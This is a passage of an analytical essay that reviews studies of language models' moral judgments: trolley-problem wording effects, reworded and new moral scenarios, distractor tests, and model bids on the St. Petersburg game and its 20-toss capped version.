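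The request for a death count may also have contributed. Himmelreich's list of prompts shows it in the original version but not in the described or neutral ones. The list abbreviates some prompts, so it is unclear whether the models saw the request in those versions.

Himmelreich thinks the refusals and evasions hide a utilitarian disposition, but a further version in his supplement makes this doubtful. It names the trolley problem and asks "Should you pull the lever?" GPT-4o gave a clear answer in 97% of runs: no in 59% and yes in 38%. The wording therefore affected which verdict GPT-4o gave as well as whether it gave one. GPT-4o may have taken "you" literally and answered that an AI system should not make such decisions.

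GPT-4o's answers also changed over time. On 5 March, it answered yes to the original prompt in about 30% of runs, and this rate was steady throughout the session. Nine days later, the same version of the model answered yes in 14% of runs. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters, which operate outside the model, but he could not confirm this. He ran all the prompt versions in the table on the later date, so the change over time probably does not explain the differences between their results.

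GPT-4o's answers therefore depend on how the prompt is worded, but they don't show that it memorised a verdict. If the name were enough to trigger the textbook answer, GPT-4o should have said yes to the original prompt far more often than it did. It gave the textbook answer to the neutral prompt almost every time, but it could have remembered the facts of the case and judged from those.

The described prompt cannot show whether a model is recalling or reasoning, because it still includes the trolley, the lever and the five people tied to the tracks, and a model could easily recognise the case from those details without its name.

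### Footbridge, where the description changes more than the refusals

On Footbridge, the reasoning models changed most. When the prompt described the case instead of naming it, o3-mini's yes answers rose from 2% to 71% and o3's from 5% to 43%. Much of the rise again came from a drop in refusals, from 86% to none for o3-mini and from 55% to 30% for o3. A user who asks whether to push someone off a bridge can sound like a person in a real crisis. Himmelreich reports that o1-mini directed the user to mental health resources in 28 of its Footbridge responses in the original study.

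But the models also gave different verdicts when they did answer. o3-mini said yes in 2 of its 14 clear answers to the original prompt and in 71 of its 100 clear answers to the described prompt. For o3, yes answers rose from 5 of 45 (11%) to 43 of 70 (61%). These comparisons are rough, because 14 answers are very few and the models might have given a different mix of verdicts in the cases they refused.

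o3's answers about pushing look more like recall than anything in the Switch results. With the neutral prompt, which names the case and produced hardly any refusals to answer, o3 gave the textbook answer against pushing in 88% of runs. When the prompt told the story, o3 gave that answer in only 27% of runs. The name may have led o3 to recall the usual verdict, and the description may have led it to compare the numbers of deaths.

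The neutral prompt also asks a different question from the described one, "Is it morally permissible?" rather than "Should I?" If someone ought to push the stranger, then pushing is permissible, so a consistent model should say yes to the first question at least as often as to the second. But o3 said yes 9% of the time to the neutral prompt and 43% of the time to the described one, so the change of question probably doesn't explain the gap. I would not put much weight on this argument, though, since models are not always consistent and the phrase "morally permissible" might itself prompt textbook answers.

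GPT-4o-mini's answers do fit that logic. It almost never advised pushing, but it called pushing permissible in 92% of runs. Himmelreich writes in the closing summary that the non-reasoning models answered yes in 0% of runs on every Footbridge prompt except the one about permissibility, but GPT-4o-mini also answered yes to the original prompt in 7% of runs. Its answers deserve some caution, because it chose "Yes, don't pull the lever" in 91% of runs when Himmelreich asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?", although it had said yes to pulling the lever in every run of the original prompt.

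GPT-4o rejected pushing in at least 97% of runs of every version. It might be applying a rule against killing someone as a means, or it might be recalling a textbook answer learned too well for these changes to matter.

### Does reasoning make the answers more utilitarian?

The supposed effect of reasoning disappears on Switch when the prompt describes the case, because all four models answered yes in at least 94% of those runs. A gap remains on Footbridge, where the two reasoning models answered yes to the described prompt in 71% and 43% of runs and the other two never did.

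Still, GPT-4o and o3 are different models, and reasoning may not be the difference that matters. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, avoided this problem by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. He tested five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 moral scenarios, with three runs in each mode. Turning reasoning on changed the majority verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model. The ethical theories the models gave as their basis shifted only slightly, and not in the same direction across models.

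All five models called it permissible to pull the lever when the prompt described Switch. With reasoning off or at its lowest setting, four of the five rejected the push in Footbridge, and only Gemini 3 Flash allowed it. There is therefore little sign that these models have become utilitarian in general. However, Madur used light reasoning settings. Claude averaged 33 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per call, compared with 2,639 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, so Claude's results are little evidence of how it would answer after longer reasoning.

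Madur also admits that, on the easier scenarios, he has no clean way to tell a memorised answer from a reasoned one.

### Prompts that would separate the explanations

Himmelreich's tests lack a prompt that describes the case without naming it and asks whether the act is morally permissible. Such a prompt would be most useful for o3 on Footbridge. If o3 answered yes in at least 40% of runs, the name probably held the figure down to 9% in the neutral version. If the figure stayed near 9%, the wording of the question would be the better explanation. The request for a death count would have to be the same in every version.

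Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the missing prompt for Switch in *R.U.Psycho?*. They told the story in full, with a trolley driver in place of the bystander, and asked whether it was morally permissible to turn the trolley. GPT-4o said yes in 96.8% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 98.8%, so both almost always gave a verdict. The comparison is approximate because the prompts told each model to act as a survey participant with a given surname. The story also mentioned that "Mrs. Foot" had arranged for the workman to be on the side track, which is quite a strong clue to its source.

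Even with the missing prompt, a memorised verdict on Switch would be hard to detect, because the textbook answer fits the facts in every version. The swapped case, in which pulling the lever kills five to save one, could reveal such a verdict if the prompt named the trolley problem and asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. If GPT-4o was recalling the verdict, it should still say yes. Evasion should be less of a problem with this question, because GPT-4o answered it clearly in every run of the neutral prompt.

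An evasive response would be evidence of neither recall nor reasoning, so it would need its own category. Some models may evade often. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) lists several trolley responses in which that small model wrote that there was no one right answer and never chose. Evasion could also easily distort the results of a Pascal's mugging test, because a model that declines to give financial advice may seem to have rejected the gamble.

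Schelb and colleagues also wrote a version without a trolley, about an air traffic controller with a single runway. The controller has cleared a light aircraft, with only its pilot aboard, for an emergency landing when a plane carrying five people also needs the runway. GPT-4o chose to turn the trolley in every run, but it revoked the pilot's permission in only 75.2% of runs. Qwen 2.5 72B's rate fell from 100% to 45.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B stayed at 100%.

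Schelb and colleagues treat the two stories as equivalent and interpret the drops as inconsistency. But the workman on the side track is safe until the driver turns the trolley, while the pilot is already in danger and has been promised the runway. Someone could reasonably turn the trolley and also keep the promise to the pilot. The stories would match more closely if the controller diverted the failing passenger plane towards a pilot who was not already in danger.

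## Published moral questions reworded, and new ones written for the test

The trolley problem is so famous that it is recognizable from almost any description. Most moral questions that researchers ask language models are more ordinary, such as whether it is wrong to cheat in a marathon or kind to drive a friend to work when his car has broken down. These questions may still be in a model's training data, because the papers that used them are online. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but three use a fixed set of cases, which newer models may have been trained on.

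One remedy is to change a few words in a published question so that it means something else. Another is to write new questions that no model can have read.

### A few words changed

In 2023, a team led by Danica Dillion reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. Some researchers concluded that models could replace human participants in psychology studies. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the match depended on familiar wording. They took 30 of the scenarios, put them into the form "Person X did such and such", and wrote a second version of each that kept most of the words but changed the meaning. One pair differs by a single letter: Person X cuts off a local elder's beard to shame him in the original, and to shave him in the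 reworded version.

The researchers asked 374 people in the United States to rate either the originals or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3.1 70B, and CENTAUR, which is that Llama model trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. The models received a few example scenarios with ratings.

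In the table, the first three columns of figures are correlations. The last column gives the average distance, in points on the rating scale, between the ratings of an original question and its reworded version.

| Rater | With people, original items | With people, reworded items | Own ratings, original against reworded | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
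| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

All four models agreed almost perfectly with people on the original questions and much less on the reworded ones. The rewording changed people's ratings by more than two points on average, but changed GPT-4o-mini's by less than half a point.

One original item describes someone who works on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. In the reworded version, the prisoners are rightfully convicted. People's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 3.86 to 3.81. It is hard to see why the two campaigns should get nearly the same score, because the prisoners' guilt or innocence is the most important fact about whether to release them. The model's second rating is not absurd on its own, since people disagreed widely about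 the reworded campaign and some presumably approved of it.

GPT-4o-mini made the same kind of mistake elsewhere. It rated paying off debts before buying food for one's children as highly as paying them off before buying things for oneself. It also rated running on the course to win a marathon as harshly as taking a shortcut to win it. People's average rating switched between ethical and unethical in eight of the 30 pairs, though only barely in one of them, while GPT-4o-mini's never did. Its ratings did respond somewhat to the changes. Its rating for setting traps to kill stray cats rose from −3.96 to −1.59 when the animals were rats, while people's average rose from −2.78 to 1.24.

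These mistakes are hard to excuse as sensible corrections of a typing error. People and models got the same instructions, which said that some words might be surprising but were not errors, and asked for a rating anyway.

The human ratings are an imperfect standard, though. Some of the reworded items are very odd, such as the one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, and an average near zero may mean only that people did not know how to judge them. Ratings of the reworded items also cluster closer to the middle of the scale, which tends to lower correlations. And people seem to have missed some changes themselves. On average, they rated helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection 1.76, on the ethical side, when the original had him crossing it. None of this explains the result for the prisoners, where the change was clear and people responded to it strongly.

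The evidence is also weaker for Llama and CENTAUR than for the two GPT models. Their ratings were more stable than people's, but the difference in correlations was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A separate test did find that rewording affected their ratings differently from people's. On average, their ratings moved a little more than half as far as people's did. CENTAUR's extra training on human responses made almost no difference.

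All four models are now old, and none is a reasoning model. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1 came out in July 2024, and GPT-3.5-Turbo is older. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how current models would do. Testing current models would take little work, because the paper prints all 60 items. The closest evidence from 2026 is the riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues, in which newer models still often treated riddles as trick questions after the tricks had been removed.

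The rewordings test whether a model responds to a changed fact when most of the wording stays the same. They do not establish that the models had memorised verdicts on these 30 scenarios, especially as Schröder and colleagues had already edited many of the originals to fit the common format. They argue more broadly that models extend what they have learned to text with similar wording, even when its meaning is different. If so, a model could approve of a campaign to release convicted prisoners because such campaigns usually concern innocent people, even if it had never read that sentence. It might also turn down a stranger's offer of a vast reward because the offer sounds like a scam, without recalling Pascal's mugger.

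### New scenarios with the relevant facts buried

A reworded question still has a familiar answer that can mislead a model, so researchers need new questions to see how models do without one. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) wrote some for *Discerning What Matters*, partly because they thought published scenarios make moral judgment too easy. The writer of such a scenario has usually left out everything irrelevant, used words like "steal" or "lie" that indicate what is at stake, and ended with a clear choice. Snoswell and colleagues found that only one of the 69 papers gave models a raw stream of information and had them pick out the morally relevant details.

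The first of two experiments used 12 published scenarios. One was the well-known story of Heinz, whose dying wife needs a drug that costs twice as much as he can raise. For each scenario, six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3) had to list up to five morally relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each mattered, recommend an action, and say what else would be useful to know.

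Twenty-two members of the public answered the same questions for three scenarios each, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each one. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks, without knowing which came from a model.

The second experiment used 12 new scenarios from an unpublished collection of stories. GPT-4o edited the stories, for example to remove morally loaded words, and a moral philosopher chose the best 12. In one, Ethan, a cat rescue volunteer, visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a cat. The text mentions the warm day, the recent rain, Ethan's height and a passing train, but also that the three children are thin, have holes in their clothes and try to hug him. Ethan reports all this to his boss, who tells him not to tell anyone else. The word "neglect" never appears, so a good answer depends on recognizing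 that the problem is now the children, not the cat.

This time there were two human comparison groups, another 22 members of the public and 12 professional moral philosophers. The researchers again kept the best answer from each group for each scenario, and 586 people judged the pairs.

The researchers estimated each model's strength from the comparisons it won and lost, much as chess players are rated from their games. For the task of identifying relevant features, the table shows these estimates as the chance that a judge would prefer the model's answer to the public's. It gives a figure only where the difference from an even chance was statistically significant.

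| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

On the published scenarios, no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and each did significantly better on at least one. On the new scenarios, three models were worse than the public at identifying the relevant features, and two of these, Claude and Gemini, were also worse at weighing them. The models still gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as the public, and Gemini was better at noticing what further information would help. The researchers were surprised that the philosophers did no better than the public on any task.

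This reversal is roughly what one would expect if the models had relied on memory for the published scenarios. But the new scenarios also had plainer vocabulary and far more irrelevant detail, such as a grandmother's blue hair or the colour of a hospital wall, which might distract a model even if it had never relied on memory. Separating these explanations would require adding irrelevant detail to the published scenarios and removing it from the new ones.

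The human standard may also have changed between the experiments, because each percentage compares a model with the best answers from a small group of people, and the two groups were different. If the second group happened to write better answers, every model would seem to have got worse. The judges also changed, from mostly North American to mostly British. These are reasons to be cautious about a shift from 53% to 41%, particularly since each experiment had only 12 scenarios.

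The new scenarios also raise issues that a model's training data may already cover. In one, a terminally ill woman asks her grandson to have her life support switched off. In another, a woman confesses that she slept with a friend's boyfriend and asks a mutual friend to keep it secret. No model could have memorised these texts, but medical ethicists have discussed requests to end life support for decades, and a model could easily have learned the usual view. The experiment therefore rules out a memorised answer to the exact scenario but not to the issue it raises.

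### The same cases with and without clutter

In July 2026, members of the same research group published a larger test that could measure the effect of irrelevant material on its own (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*). The researchers had GPT-5.4 write more than 4,500 short moral scenarios and selected 1,000 that covered a wide range of moral concerns and settings. They then added irrelevant material by putting a short happy, sad or neutral story before the scenario, inserting irrelevant details into it, or placing an unrelated conversation before it.

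Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each scenario, once with this material and once without it. All used a high level of reasoning. The added material should make no moral difference, so a model that can identify what matters should give much the same list both times.

To compare the lists, the researchers used an embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They matched each feature in one list to the closest feature in the other, then averaged the similarity scores, which have a maximum of 1. As a baseline, they compared the answers each model gave to unrelated scenarios, and the averages were between 0.57 and 0.69. When they added clutter to the same scenario, the averages were between 0.80 and 0.86, well above the baseline for every model. A much smaller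 and older model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored around 0.61 or lower in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least a serious failure.

Kilov and colleagues conclude in their 2026 paper that current models usually identify the same morally relevant features despite distracting details, a more optimistic result than they reported in 2025. Because the 2026 study tested different models, it doesn't explain why the earlier ones struggled with the new scenarios. But it suggests that distracting details alone would no longer cause much trouble.

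However, the similarity score could hide an important omission. In an invented example, a model lists ten features for the clean scenario but misses one of them in the cluttered version. If nine features have close matches at 0.88 and the missing one's nearest match is only 0.61, the average is still 0.85. In the cat rescue story, the missing feature might be the hungry children. The clutter significantly changed how many features most models listed. Kilov and colleagues think this mainly reflects how finely the models divided up the same considerations, but they acknowledge that their measure may have missed real moral differences. They also point out that a model could score perfectly by giving the same generic list every time.

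More basically, this test cannot replace the rewordings because a model does well on it by giving the same answer after an irrelevant change, while the prisoner example requires the model to change its answer after a relevant one. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the original and reworded items had a correlation of 0.99, so it would look excellent if only stability mattered. So would a model that still overrode the parents in Soffer and colleagues' transfusion case after the parents had consented.

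*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) found that distractions did shift models' moral judgments. Emotional material unrelated to a case shifted them by more than 30%, even when the case was fairly clear, according to the summary in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026). The July study used that paper's short stories as one of its distractions, but it compared lists of relevant features, and a model could list the same features twice and still weigh them differently. Shaw and colleagues also caution that what counts as morally irrelevant is subjective and depends on the context.

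This difference between listing considerations and weighing them matters a great deal for Pascalian gambles. Almost any model asked about one will presumably mention the tiny probability and the enormous payoff. Fanatics and people who reject fanaticism differ in how much weight they give those two facts.

### What Lazar and colleagues say about the newest models

The philosopher Seth Lazar, who worked on all the studies by Kilov and colleagues, has become fairly optimistic about the newest models. He bases this partly on a reanalysis of MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria. Strong models' answers had met only about 60% to 75% of these criteria. To give models the same task as the philosophers, Zhu and Lazar asked them to write marking criteria themselves. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the criteria from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and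 Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had included.

They also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reworded 44% of them, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The new criteria may well be fairer, but language models helped to write them, and more general criteria are usually easier to meet, so the size of the increase is not very strong evidence that the original answers were good.

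Small models did surprisingly well at writing criteria. Llama 3.2 3B covered 81% of the philosophers' points, although its own answers to the dilemmas scored only 54%. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that even small models have a good deal of moral knowledge. That seems right, but a model could also produce a long list of standard considerations from memory. Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas and say it leaves open whether the models reach their judgments for the right reasons, so a good analysis could still be a facsimile of moral reasoning.

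Lazar goes further in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay on the group's recent work. He describes "local" moral competence, the ability to reason well about a single case, as solved or solvable, at least for cases presented as text. He also writes that models are better than humans, including philosophers, at identifying morally relevant features. The group's own evidence for this second claim is mixed. In the 2025 experiment with new scenarios, the philosophers did about as well as the public at this task, and three of the six models did worse than the public. The larger 2026 study had no human comparison group. Zhu and Lazar did compare models with philosophers, and found that more than twice as many points appeared only in the models' criteria as appeared only in the philosophers'. But many of the models' extra points were about how to frame an analysis or connect its reasoning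 to a conclusion, not about the facts of the case.

He is more cautious about "global" competence, which includes whether a model's judgments about different cases fit together. In an experiment he describes, his team wrote 100 ladders of seven statements, each statement more attractive than the last because one quantity increases. An invented example is a charity that saves one life, then five, then twenty. The models repeatedly chose between each statement and 30 unrelated alternatives. If a model chooses saving five lives over some alternative in 60% of trials, it should choose saving twenty over that alternative at least as often. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a model given only the initial stage of training.

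The models seemed more coherent on subjects close to those covered in their later training. Lazar suggests that the stable character they acquire in this training may not extend far beyond it, though his team has not yet tested this. If he is right, a model might handle familiar dilemmas consistently but become erratic when a similar choice appears in an unusual setting.

The ladder method would suit Pascalian gambles well, because each rung could offer the same prize at better odds. As the odds improve, a model with a consistent attitude to risk should accept the gamble at least as often, whether the offer comes from a mugger or a research council. In the same essay, Lazar says that AI systems will need to learn how to weigh tiny chances of astronomical harm against likely everyday downsides, which he considers one of the hardest problems in moral philosophy. The scenarios in his group's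 studies offer little evidence about this skill. None of the 24 used in 2025 includes a numerical probability, and for the 1,000 written in 2026, GPT-5.4 was instructed to use everyday settings and avoid far-fetched cases.

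## The St. Petersburg game and its capped version

Unlike everyday moral scenarios, the St. Petersburg game has exact probabilities and prizes, and it has produced the closest thing to a controlled test of how language models treat tiny chances of enormous payoffs. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models what they would pay to play the game, then changed its rules. Most models offered a small sum for the original, which is the textbook answer. When the game was limited to 20 tosses, nearly all of them offered its expected value, $21. About a dozen models therefore offered more for the limited game than for the original, although the limit can only make the game worse.

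### The rules, and what people pay

The player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first toss is heads and doubles with each additional toss, so a first heads on toss *n* wins 2<sup>*n*</sup> dollars. Half of all games pay $2, and three quarters pay $4 or less.

A first heads on toss *n* requires *n* − 1 tails and then a heads, which has a probability of 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Multiplying this by the prize of 2<sup>*n*</sup> dollars always gives $1, so each possible toss adds a dollar to the expected value:

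½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The series never ends, so the expected value is infinite. Someone who followed expected value theory would pay any price to play, even $1 million, although the chance of winning that much back is only 1 in 524,288.

*The St. Petersburg Paradox*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits the puzzle to Nicolaus Bernoulli and dates it to 1713. His version used a die. *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (Neugebauer, 2010) reports that the mathematician Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin in 1728. The puzzle is named after the St. Petersburg journal in which Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli discussed it.

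People are rarely willing to pay more than $10 to play, according to *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (Peters, 2011). Neugebauer's economics students in Hanover offered much less. They bid their own money in an auction where the highest bidder played and paid the second-highest bid, which gives bidders little reason to understate what the game is worth to them. Prizes started at €1 and were half the size of those in the rules above. The median bid was €1.85 with no stated maximum prize. In three other groups, it was €1.50 with a maximum prize of €250, €2.01 with €1,000 and €2.00 with €10,000. The differences were not statistically significant, so the students apparently gave little or no weight to the largest prizes.

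Neugebauer also surveyed 361 people, mostly students, to find out where people stop caring about a larger maximum prize. The median price they said they would pay rose from €1 to €3 as the maximum went from €10 to €32, and stayed at €3 for maximums of €50, €100 and €1,000. He concludes that people ignore chances smaller than about 1 in 32.

If a player follows such a rule and ignores every outcome less likely than 1 in 1,024, only the first ten tosses count. Each adds a dollar to the expected value, so the game is worth $10. Daniel Bernoulli instead proposed that the value of money grows with the logarithm of a person's wealth, so that each doubling of a fortune adds the same amount of value. On his theory, someone with $100 should pay about $8 to play, and someone with $10,000 about $14.

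Someone who accepts Daniel Bernoulli's theory can still be a fanatic. The theory values wealth by its logarithm, which has no upper limit, so if the prizes grew much faster than doubling, the same person should be willing to pay almost everything they owned for a tiny chance of the largest ones. A low bid in the ordinary game, from a person or a model, is therefore weaker evidence against fanaticism than it may seem.

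### What the models bid

Huang and colleagues tested models from as recently as April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. They gave each model the rules and asked, "What's the maximum amount you're willing to pay each time?" Each model answered with a single number, 10 times at temperature 0 and 30 times at temperature 0.7. (Temperature controls the randomness of a model's word choice, which is very low at 0.) The researchers took the median of each model's bids.

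At temperature 0, 25 of the 28 models made a finite bid, with a median of $20. At temperature 0.7, 26 did, with a median of $10. These bids are small and finite, like people's, but they are several times higher than the bids of Neugebauer's students, even after doubling the students' figures to allow for their smaller prizes. A player who pays $20 has one chance in 16 of making a profit.

The prompt asked for a specific number "e.g., 10, 20, 100, etc.", and each median matches one of these examples, so the models might have picked a plausible number from the prompt without much reasoning about the game. A second version of the prompt gave no examples and asked first for the game's expected value and then, on a separate line, for the maximum payment. With this version, 23 models made finite bids at each temperature, and the medians were $10 at temperature 0 and $20 at 0.7. These results make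 it less likely that the examples fully explain the bids.

These results also show that a model can state the game's expected value without bidding that amount. Huang and colleagues excluded several older or smaller models, such as Llama 3 70B, because they could not work out the expected value. The remaining 28 could, but even when the prompt asked them to state it first, only five made an infinite bid.

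The researchers turned off reasoning mode for every model except o3 and Grok-4, which did not allow it and ran at a medium setting. Since most models could not work through the problem at length before answering, the results are limited evidence of what they would do with reasoning on.

### The game with a limit of 20 tosses

In the capped game, the player tosses the coin at most 20 times. If heads comes up, the player wins the usual prize for the toss on which it first appears. If all 20 tosses land tails, the player wins 2<sup>20</sup> dollars, or $1,048,576.

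The expected value is now finite, at $21. Each of the 20 tosses contributes $1 as before, and the outcome of 20 tails adds another $1 because it has a 1 in 2<sup>20</sup> chance of paying 2<sup>20</sup> dollars.

Huang and colleagues classified a bid of exactly $21 as "computationally rational", along with infinite bids and others that break the limits of the game. Of the 28 models, 25 met this definition at temperature 0 and 26 at temperature 0.7. They treat tracking of the $21 figure as the main pattern.

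A bid of $21 is defensible on its own. Many people would consider expected value a sensible guide to a small purchase, and a model may have treated the question as a request for the fair price. But the bid relies heavily on remote chances. Outcomes with probabilities below 1 in 1,000 contribute $12 of the $21, including $2 from prizes of about $1 million, each with about a one-in-a-million chance.

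Recall alone does not predict this result. The capped game keeps the coin, the doubling prizes and the question about price, so a model that relied on these surface features should have made its usual small bid. Nearly all the models took the limit into account, unlike with the altered riddles, where models often answered as though nothing had changed. But the capped game is not new either. Neugebauer notes that the mathematician Alexis Fontaine proposed a 20-toss limit in 1764, so a model might have learned how to price that version too.

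The paper's "human-like" category is harder to accept. A model counted as human-like if it bid less for the capped game than for the original. Only one model did so at temperature 0, and none did at 0.7. But Neugebauer found no significant difference between people's bids for capped and uncapped games, so someone who would pay $4 for either game would be typical of his students but would not count as human-like. Huang and colleagues based their categories on earlier research on risk and acknowledge that they did not run the same prompts on people, which they list as a limitation.

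### More plays, more money and different jobs

Huang and colleagues also changed the player's circumstances in three ways:

- In repeated play, the model has $10,000 and can play 100 times, paying the same price each time, so it can afford at most $100 per play.
- In the wealth test, it has either $100 or $10,000.
- In the occupation test, it is a sorter of farm products, a registered nurse or a computer systems manager. The average wages for these jobs in Washington are $37,007, $118,886 and $235,283.

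The table shows how many of the 28 models fell into each category. A few figures come from subtraction using the paper's totals. Models "at the limit" are in the computationally rational category. They bid $100 in repeated play, and all the money available or an infinite amount in the wealth test. "Human-like" bids increase with the number of plays, the player's wealth or the wage, but stay below any such limit. The remaining models are "in between", usually because their bids did not change or changed in the wrong direction.

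| Change | Temperature | Human-like | In between | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-toss limit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 25 |
| 20-toss limit | 0.7 | 0 | 2 | 26 |
| Repeated play | 0 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Repeated play | 0.7 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| Wealth | 0 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| Wealth | 0.7 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| Occupation | 0 | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| Occupation | 0.7 | 6 | 22 | 0 |

It makes sense to pay somewhat more per play for a long series, because a long series is more likely to include a large prize. Neugebauer describes an experiment in which people did so. He also cites the mathematician William Feller's formula for a fair price, which depends on the number of plays. The formula gives about $6.60 per play for 100 plays with these prizes, but it is accurate only for very long series.

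A price of $100 is far above that. The player stakes the entire $10,000 and would almost certainly need at least one prize of $8,192 or more to win it back, which has about a 2.4% chance of happening in 100 plays. About half the models were at the limit at this price, and 22 were when the prompt asked for the expected value first.

The wealth test is more striking if the models at the limit bid their full $10,000. A model that pays that much for a single play has one chance in 8,192 of making a profit. Someone who rejects gambles with tiny chances of success would not make that bid just because they had the money. But the published counts don't separate bids of $10,000 from infinite bids, so we can't tell how many models took that risk.

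The occupation results are much weaker evidence of a fault. With the annual wage as the player's wealth, Daniel Bernoulli's theory gives prices between about $16 and $19 for the three workers. A model that followed the theory but rounded its answers to the nearest $10 would bid $20 each time. A model that ignored improbable outcomes would also bid the same amount for each worker, because that rule doesn't depend on the player's job. Both models would fall into the middle category even though each follows a principle.

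### Telling the model to imagine being human

Huang and colleagues then tried to make the models' bids more human-like by adding the words "Imagine you are a human" to the question. Each model had one result for each of the four changes, for a total of 112. At temperature 0, the added words increased the number of human-like results from 13 to 27 and reduced the number at the limit from 53 to 40, but 84 of the 112 results stayed in the same category, including 11 that were human-like both times. At temperature 0.7, human-like results rose only from 17 to 22.

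In the original game, the cue had no consistent effect on the price. At both temperatures, four models lowered their bids, seven raised them and 17 left them unchanged.

Telling the model to imagine being human had a larger effect on the capped game, but only when the prompt also asked for the expected value. When the prompt asked only for a price, the instruction lowered two bids at temperature 0 and four at 0.7. When the prompt asked for the expected value first, the instruction lowered 16 and 20. Perhaps many models ordinarily interpret "the maximum amount you're willing to pay" as a request to calculate a fair price. Asking for the calculation separately and mentioning a human player makes it clearer that the bid can differ from the expected value. If so, some of the $21 bids may reflect how the models interpreted the question more than how they weigh risk.

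The researchers also examined instruction tuning, which trains a text-predicting model to follow requests, by comparing three pairs of Alibaba's Qwen models. One model in each pair had this training, and the other was listed as the base model without it. Bids fell in 25 of 48 comparisons at temperature 0, and the number of results at the limit fell from 17 of 42 to 8. Human-like results rose only from 2 to 5. Most results did not change category. The number that improved is given as 10 in the paper's text but 12 in its summary table. At temperature 0.7, human-like results fell from 3 to 1.

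These figures come from only three pairs of models. The 42 results count each wealth test twice and each occupation test three times, so they provide less evidence than 42 separate tests would. They give little reason to think that instruction tuning taught these models a consistent attitude to risk, but they can hardly rule out that it did so in other models.

### A lower price for the better game

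Huang and colleagues' published figures allow the two prices to be checked for consistency, though they do not make this comparison themselves. If the same tosses decide both the original game and the capped one, the two games pay the same whenever heads comes up within 20 tosses. If the first 20 tosses are all tails, the capped game pays $1,048,576, while the original continues and pays at least $2,097,152.

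The original therefore statewise dominates the capped game, because it never pays less and sometimes pays at least twice as much. The payoffs differ in only about one in a million games, so someone who ignores very small probabilities could reasonably offer the same price for both, as could someone who gains no utility from money beyond the first million dollars. A fanatic would pay more for the original, but nobody has a reason to pay less for it, whatever they think about fanaticism. A model that offers $10 for the original and $21 for the capped game is offering $11 more for a game that never pays more.

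The paper does not list each model's bids, but the medians and counts give a minimum for how many models did this. At temperature 0, the median bid for the original game was $20, so at least 14 of the 28 models bid $20 or less. In the capped game, all but three models were in the computationally rational category. Even if those three were among the 14, at least 11 models bid no more than $20 for the original game and $21 or more for the capped one. The last column of the table gives a lower minimum, in case the published medians leave out the models with infinite bids.

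| Prompt | Temperature | Median bid, original game | Not at the limit, capped game | Least number offering less for the original | The same, if medians leave out infinite bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | 0 | $20 | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| Price only | 0.7 | $10 | 2 | 12 | 11 |
| Expected value first | 0 | $10 | 3 | 11 | 9 |
| Expected value first | 0.7 | $20 | 3 | 11 | 9 |

The arithmetic assumes that any capped-game bids classed as infeasible were too high, for example above the largest possible prize. This seems safe because the category also includes infinite bids. Bidding that much would be a separate mistake, but the bid would still be higher than the model's bid for the original game.

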